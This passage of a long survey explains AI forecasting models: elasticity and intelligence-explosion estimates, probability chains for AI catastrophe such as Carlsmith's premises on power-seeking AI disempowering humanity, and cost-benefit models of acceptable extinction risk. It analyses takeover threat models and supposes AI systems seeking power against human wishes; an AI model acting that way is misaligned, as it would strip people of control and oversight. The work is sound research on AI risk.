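| 1 | 1,000-fold | none |
| 2 | about 250,000-fold | none |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so a millionfold rise in L shrinks the second term almost to nothing and output is about 1/0.5, or 2. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the same rise in L makes the second term a thousand times larger. Squaring the sum in brackets then gives an output of about 500², or 250,000.

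A value of σ just below 1 rules out unlimited growth but still allows an enormous gain. For forecasts of the next few years, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters more than the difference between 0.95 and 1.05.

Whitfill and Wu combine the elasticity with the returns to research to find when software alone could produce an explosion, with chips fixed:

- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research. With equal shares, that means r above 2.
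- If σ is below 1, φ has to exceed 1. Ideas would then have to get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last case fairly implausible. An r of 1.3 therefore implies an explosion only if σ is above 1.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between computation and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more a company's ratio of computation to staff rises in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations.

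Whitfill and Wu then measured the computing input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its total research computation. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as those models grow. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and this version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

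Data from the same companies and years support either a possible explosion or an almost complete bottleneck, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computation and assumed that it was always a third of training computation. A different but constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption holds the number of possible experiments constant throughout. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

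The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold for an explosion to be possible. It would still allow a 75-fold gain in the millionfold example.

### Bottlenecks that shrink

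A low elasticity has a different effect if AI keeps taking over the tasks that hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks with an elasticity below 1. Better technology increases both efficiency, which produces more research per unit of computation, and capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency alone would still leave research limited by those tasks.

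In a task model of this type, the ceiling on output is proportional to the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). The ceiling rises as that share shrinks because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Halving the share raises the ceiling fourfold at σ = 0.5 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, so output can keep growing quickly if AI keeps halving the share at short intervals. But the model covers only the replacement of human thought and leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

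The number of researchers who can usefully work at once also limits growth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need ways to avoid repeating each other's work. If the methods for dividing up research improve as fast as research input grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, it never happens. Nobody has measured this properly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents stop helping.

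### The takeoff half of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model also simulates what happens after the automated coder arrives. Once AI does all the coding, computing power for experiments becomes the main constraint, and faster coding helps less and less. Further acceleration then depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste gets more progress out of the same computing power, so research can accelerate even if the elasticity is low.

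In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tested whether improvements in research taste could sustain acceleration without more coding or computing power. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 20% longer than the last, so growth slowed. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of all simulations they sped up at least as much as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

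That ratio comes from three estimates: how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median ones, how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the change from AI 2027 came from the second estimate. The modellers had no direct measurements of it, so they based it on how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other skills.

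The model's actual takeoffs are faster than the taste-only test suggests, because companies keep adding computing power. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

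Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds for three of those loops. It estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% that better chip technology would, and 80% that producing more chips would. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower, since someone has to build the factories. A forecaster who thinks an explosion requires new chips can therefore consider one likely but expect it years later than someone who thinks better software is enough.

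### From research to the whole economy

Economists disagree about growth for related reasons, although their models usually cover all work instead of AI research alone. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the optimistic case in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would do little for productivity over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti (2026) get both slow and explosive growth from the same model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add links between fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

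| Forecast | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade | AI lowers costs in a limited set of tasks and does not speed up research |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | σ of 0.3; machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Infinite income before 2060 | σ of 0.3; a gap of 9.5 points; no task stays human for ever |
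| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years | Full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth | AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks |

Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving there, and got a total gain of less than 1% over the decade. A calculation of this form can't produce an explosion, whatever the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs the same year and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, or about 7% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite both estimates.

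The decade is not over, and the evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either figure. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and the reply to it.

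Erdil and Besiroglu's result follows from letting machines do the work of people. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are not enough workers to go with them. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears and output becomes proportional to capital. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. If machines did every task, capital would grow by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines also became four times as productive, capital and output would grow by 27% a year. Growth would keep rising as long as machines kept improving.

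Trammell and Korinek, in a survey first issued in 2023 and since revised, similarly find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. They find that automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss regulation, which could prevent the explosion by restricting what AI may do.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model of AI automation, sets its compute requirement and feeds automation back into research in much the same way as the Full Takeoff Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with its median parameters, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034. Epoch AI doesn't claim that GATE describes the period after full automation well, so its results are more useful for the approach to an explosion than for the explosion itself.

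### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3, so the tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links, limit the whole economy. They base this value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cite the fall in computers' share of income from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. This fall is expected when the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an increasingly abundant input then falls faster than its quantity grows.

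Jones and Tonetti show how strong the effect is by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1% | 2% | 6% |
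| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At σ = 1, the gain in both rows would be infinite.

The 19% gain at σ = 0.3 depends both on the elasticity and on the assumption that everything else stays the same, which leaves the people who used to do cognitive work with nothing to do. If they are half of all workers and move into the remaining human jobs, where they are equally productive, labour in those jobs doubles and the gain rises to 48%. In practice, people would not switch so easily.

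Jones and Tonetti's full model lets machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, as they improve. Whether the model uses the historical pace or the computer industry's pace, the tasks that people still do hold growth back, rather than low returns to research. Doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of a doubling, but machines benefit from ideas so strongly that their productivity doubles 1.4 times at the historical pace and 3.3 times at the computer industry's pace. At the historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

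Nobody can test today whether some tasks will always be done by humans. At the historical pace, the answer makes almost no difference to the model's results for the next 75 years, but at the computer industry's pace it determines whether income becomes infinite before 2060.

Critics object mainly to what the model leaves out. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose number could grow with investment. Adding any of these would probably speed up growth, and letting companies target bottlenecks would ease the weak links directly. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner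 than Jones and Tonetti assume, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result. In a March draft, Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario had growth approaching 10% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor, writing in July, gives 13% for the same scenario.

Davidson and colleagues include several of the missing feedback loops, such as better software helping research in other fields and higher output paying for more research everywhere. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's results, since growth in their model also explodes once the last weak links disappear. The two groups differ most on how soon that could happen, which can't be determined from decades of data on tractors and office computers.

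Higher growth requires AI to take over nearly all the weak links, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking just one can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The low elasticity that delays AI's benefits may therefore bring some of its risks forward.

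## Why do estimates of catastrophe built from chains of probabilities differ so widely?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary even more than forecasts of growth. Twelve people reviewed the best-known calculation of this risk, and their own answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Most of them used the same method, which is to split the catastrophe into steps and multiply:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

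The vertical bar means "given", so P(A₂ | A₁) is the chance of step 2 if step 1 has happened. The formula is a rule of probability and always holds, but an estimate based on it can still be wrong if the conditional probabilities are wrong or if a catastrophe could happen without going through every step.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity against its wishes. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

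| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at skills such as science or strategy, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
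| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also gave the fifth 40%, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far from ending human control. He would add a percentage point or two to his overall estimate for scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

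Small changes to each probability compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Six steps at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. Lowering each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Few people could say whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, yet shifts of that size in either direction across all the premises produce results that differ eightfold. The same shift matters most for premises with low probabilities. Ten extra points raise the product by a quarter if the premise starts at 40%, but only by an eighth if it starts at 80%.

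When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for the premises. Doubling either of the premises he had put at 40%, or adding about eight percentage points to each of the six premises, would be enough to raise the estimate above 10%.

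### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, collected the twelve reviews. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask 21 superforecasters the same questions. The table shows the range among the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise, and the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters |
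|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 25% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10% to 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall estimate of the nine and Daniel Kokotajlo the highest. Thorstad's six probabilities multiply to 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's to 44%, about two million times as high. The premises about alignment and disempowerment account for a factor of 140,000, and the other four together for a factor of only 14. Thorstad is an outlier, but the pattern is similar without him. Ben Garfinkel's product was 0.4%, about a hundredth of Kokotajlo's, and those two also differed most on alignment (15% against 75%) and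 disempowerment (30% against 95%).

Two people can agree on the overall chance of catastrophe while assigning very different probabilities to the premises behind it. David Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar failures if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave 90% for the first and 10% for the second. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 2%, but if the technology arrived early, Wallace should be much more alarmed than the engineer.

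The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. They expected powerful and badly aligned AI but thought people would contain it. The disagreement on the last premise is partly about ethics, since it depends on how good a future run by AIs would be, and no forecasting record shows who is right about that.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. They may still have been consistent, because each median may come from a different person, and the medians of individual steps need not multiply to the median overall estimate. That explanation can't apply to Kokotajlo, whose own six probabilities multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%. One of his objections to the method was that it gives answers that are too low.

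### Ten steps to 2043

The same method can make the arrival of AI look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They gave 60% to the invention of suitable algorithms, 40% to AI learning faster than people do, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a huge expansion of chip and power production. These five steps alone multiply to 1.1%. The other five steps were avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delays that AI itself causes (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%), which bring the overall probability down to 0.4%.

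Most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and the ten-step chain's 0.4% comes from the number of steps, even though the two chains are about different events. The typical step in the ten-step chain is only slightly less likely than in Carlsmith's six-step chain. The geometric mean, which is the single probability that would give the same product if every step had it, is 58% for the ten-step chain and 61% for Carlsmith's. Ten steps at 61% would give 0.7%.

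A critic in the online discussion of the paper called the chain needlessly conjunctive, meaning it required too many separate successes. Better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that automates research could speed up work on robots. The critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average, and answering 1 in 32 on the assumption that each of the five must be above its own average. The right answer is about 1 in 2, because a high value of one quantity can offset a low value of another.

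Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional. They had already raised the later ones to allow for help from earlier progress in AI, and without that progress some would be far lower. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but the ten numbers don't show how much they raised each one, so a reader can't tell whether they raised it enough. A critic who thinks AI researchers would transform robotics within a few years would put the robot step much closer to 100%.

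### Does adding steps lower the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps give each one about 50%, so the result tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

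Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, compared with 74% on prediction markets. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had pictured the later hurdles using his original view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after seeing Trump clear the earlier ones. This one election doesn't show how often forecasters make the mistake.

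A made-up example shows how large it can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisation is fragile, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. Otherwise it is robust and each step has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 1.6%. The true answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The correct conditional probabilities start at 50% and then rise to 82%, 89% and almost 90%, because each completed step is further evidence of fragility. Multiplying them also gives 27%. Using many steps is not a problem if the forecaster updates properly, but doing so requires assigning probabilities near 90% to events that seemed about 50% likely at the start.

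Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers models in which catastrophe requires several layers of protection to fail. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give catastrophe a higher probability than they would get by simply multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, because of how the layers relate to each other.

Soares's numbers show a milder version of the effect. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for all six premises multiplied to 69%. Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20% for his three-premise version, which multiply to about 5%, the same as his longer version. The match is only weak evidence against Soares's charge, because Carlsmith was used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent.

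In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some events really do require many things to go right or wrong. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery. The chance of that is tiny, and estimating it in one step would hide why. He agreed that a shared cause, such as a very fast takeoff or general incompetence, could link the premises. But he saw no obvious link between the technical difficulty of alignment and how soon the technology arrives or how well governments respond. He was considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, however, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may already be close to losing control.

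The other way to go wrong is to leave out routes. The full probability of catastrophe is

P(chain) + P(chain fails) × P(catastrophe | chain fails)

If the chain has a probability of 5% and there is a 2% chance of catastrophe by other routes when the chain fails, the total is 6.9%. If the chance by other routes is 20%, the total is 24%, and the chain contributes about a fifth of it. Carlsmith thought the omitted routes were minor, because almost any story of AI taking power involves most of his premises. Soares mentioned one omitted route, in which somebody accidentally releases a system that doesn't look attractive to use.

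Soares also pointed out that Carlsmith had multiplied only the conditions for catastrophe. A forecaster could instead multiply the conditions for survival, such as 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a competent research culture (60%). That gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If it had a 50% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance of survival would rise to 61%. Both calculations should include the chance of reaching the outcome without meeting every listed condition. On Carlsmith's view, this matters more for survival, because humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions, whereas almost any catastrophe would involve most of his premises. Writing the argument both ways is a useful check, because a forecaster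 whose two results disagree has to work out which numbers to change.

### One set of answers, three averages

Forecasters can also get different overall estimates from the same survey answers. In 2022 the health economist Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using steps based on Carlsmith's but assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives. Multiplying their typical answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying one person's answer for the first step by another's for the second, and so on. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations.

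Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The results cluster at the low end because a high probability at one step can't offset a low one at another. An answer of 10% at one step cuts the product tenfold, and even 100% at the next doesn't raise it again.

That figure is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), taking their geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same simulations stayed near the 15% estimate of the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose essay contest Froolow had entered.

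The overall estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show the same pattern. The calculations below use 77% for "more than 77%" and 0.001% for "less than 0.001%".

| Summary | All twelve | Without Thorstad (lowest) | Without Soares (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The arithmetic mean is the right summary for a decision that depends on expected loss, such as how much to spend on prevention. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 31% should act and bet as if it were 16%. The median shows a funder whether the risk is more likely than not to be below some threshold, but it ignores how high the risk is in the worst cases. The geometric mean of odds is useful for combining forecasts from people who each have some evidence of their own. It gives great weight to estimates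 very close to 0% or 100%, so leaving out Thorstad's estimate nearly triples the result.

Froolow described the simulations as possible worlds and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk one. But if they are possible worlds, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks across them, and the analysis hardly changes the Future Fund's estimate. When the steps are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about the steps can't lower that mean by itself. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from switching to a different average.

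Froolow's better-supported point is that a single figure hides a wide spread, so finding out whether the risk is high or low could be very valuable. The most informative step was whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The 14 self-described experts put this at about 75%, while the other respondents put it at roughly 50%. That step explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

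The independent draws are a bigger problem, as Froolow acknowledged. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Kokotajlo, for example, gave at least 75% to all six of Carlsmith's premises. Mixing his answers with Thorstad's produces a combination that neither of them gave. For the nine reviewers with complete answers, the average of their individual products is 11%. Drawing the probability for each step independently from a random reviewer would give an average of 5.6%. Ignoring the links between a person's answers therefore roughly halves the estimate here, even with the arithmetic mean.

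### Whether evidence could narrow the gap

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters who disagreed about the danger of AI, to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

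The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best they found was likely to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them, or 5%. This fits the reviews of Carlsmith's report, where reviewers disagreed most about how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a failure from spreading. A forecaster can learn a great deal about when powerful AI will arrive and still have little evidence about either question.

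## How much risk do cost-benefit models accept in exchange for growth?

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, a society would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth the risk. The highest extinction risk that published models accept ranges from about 0.001% to more than 97%. Most of this range comes from different assumptions about how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, how much a year of life is worth, and whether AI would also lengthen lives.

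### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against a chance that everyone dies. Economists measure how good an outcome is for people by its *utility*, a number that rises with consumption but usually rises more and more slowly. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and death has a utility of zero. The curvature parameter γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, utility stays below ū however rich people become.

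The constant ū represents how good it is to be alive at all. Jones sets it using the value of a life in the United States, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption. Utility today is therefore 6 for every γ, so ū is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

A simplified one-off gamble illustrates the effect of γ. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises consumption 55-fold, and that consumption stays as it is without AI. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − risk) × u(55) is greater than u(1).

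| γ | Utility today | Utility at 55 times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same if AI also doubles lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.01 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.50 | 8% | 54% |

At γ = 2 or 3, the size of the economic gain hardly affects the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise it only from 14.1% to 14.3%. But each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, so doubling lifespan would justify a 50% risk even if nobody became richer.

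The acceptable risk also falls as a person's consumption rises. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a 28% risk for the same 55-fold gain, while someone with twice the average should accept only a 7% risk.

### What Jones's own tables show

The 55-fold gain comes from Jones's first model, in which society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. At γ = 1, that happens after 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. This is less than the 40% in the illustration because society stops when one more year is no longer worth the danger, well before the danger cancels out the whole gain. At γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%, and at γ = 3, after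 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the model works.

In the second model, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI. Then either growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest acceptable risk.

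| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Most of these figures are lower than in the illustration because consumption now grows by 2% a year even without AI, and extinction would end that growth too. At γ = 2, this lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 14% to 7%. Longer lives also justify less risk than before. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but Jones discounts later years, so the extra years raise the value of the future by only a third.

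When γ is 2 or 3, lengthening lives still raises the acceptable risk far more than growth does. At γ = 3, halving the death rate raises it fourteenfold, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises it by less than half. A reader who accepts γ = 3 therefore needs to know AI's effect on medicine more than its effect on GDP.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper on spending assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to pay to make it safer. If s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

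s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying 180 by a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1% gives 1.8%, so spending should be just under 1.8% of GDP.

Jones also solves a fuller model, because the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable portion. With γ at 2 and no value placed on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

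| Input | Low value | Best share of GDP | High value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that is avoidable | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

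More effective spending can raise or lower the best share of GDP to spend on reducing risk. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the avoidable risk, there is less reason to spend, but if it would eliminate 80%, a smaller budget achieves most of the reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, about half the baseline. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs but zero in a third of all runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. Widening the range for the risk to 0% to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and cut the proportion of runs with no spending to 13%.

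With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best choice is to spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics' forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If these were risks of extinction within the decade, the model would recommend spending nothing for the sceptics' figure and about 46% of GDP for the concerned group's. The forecasts ran to 2100, so 46% is too high for the coming decade, but the comparison shows that the model can do little to settle such a large disagreement about the risk. Its strongest result is for people whose estimates fall in between. At a risk of 0.5%, it recommends spending more than 5% of GDP even if life is worth only three quarters of the official figure.

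### When to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates much higher acceptable risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which focuses on lifespan. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

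This treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he also tries a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. In the simple gamble, that lowers the acceptable risk only to 93%, while a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, but a person with a curvature of 0.9 would accept only up to 7%. The risk someone would take to double their remaining years is therefore a good guide to whether they should accept Bostrom's conclusion.

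The choice in practice is when to launch, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer while people go on dying of other causes. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p the initial risk and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

A negative result means launching immediately. If the risk falls by 1% of its level each year, immediate launch is best for any initial risk up to 69%. The limit drops to 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and to about 3% if it falls by half.

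The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also show how the optimal wait changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. The waits below are for an initial risk of 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
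| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
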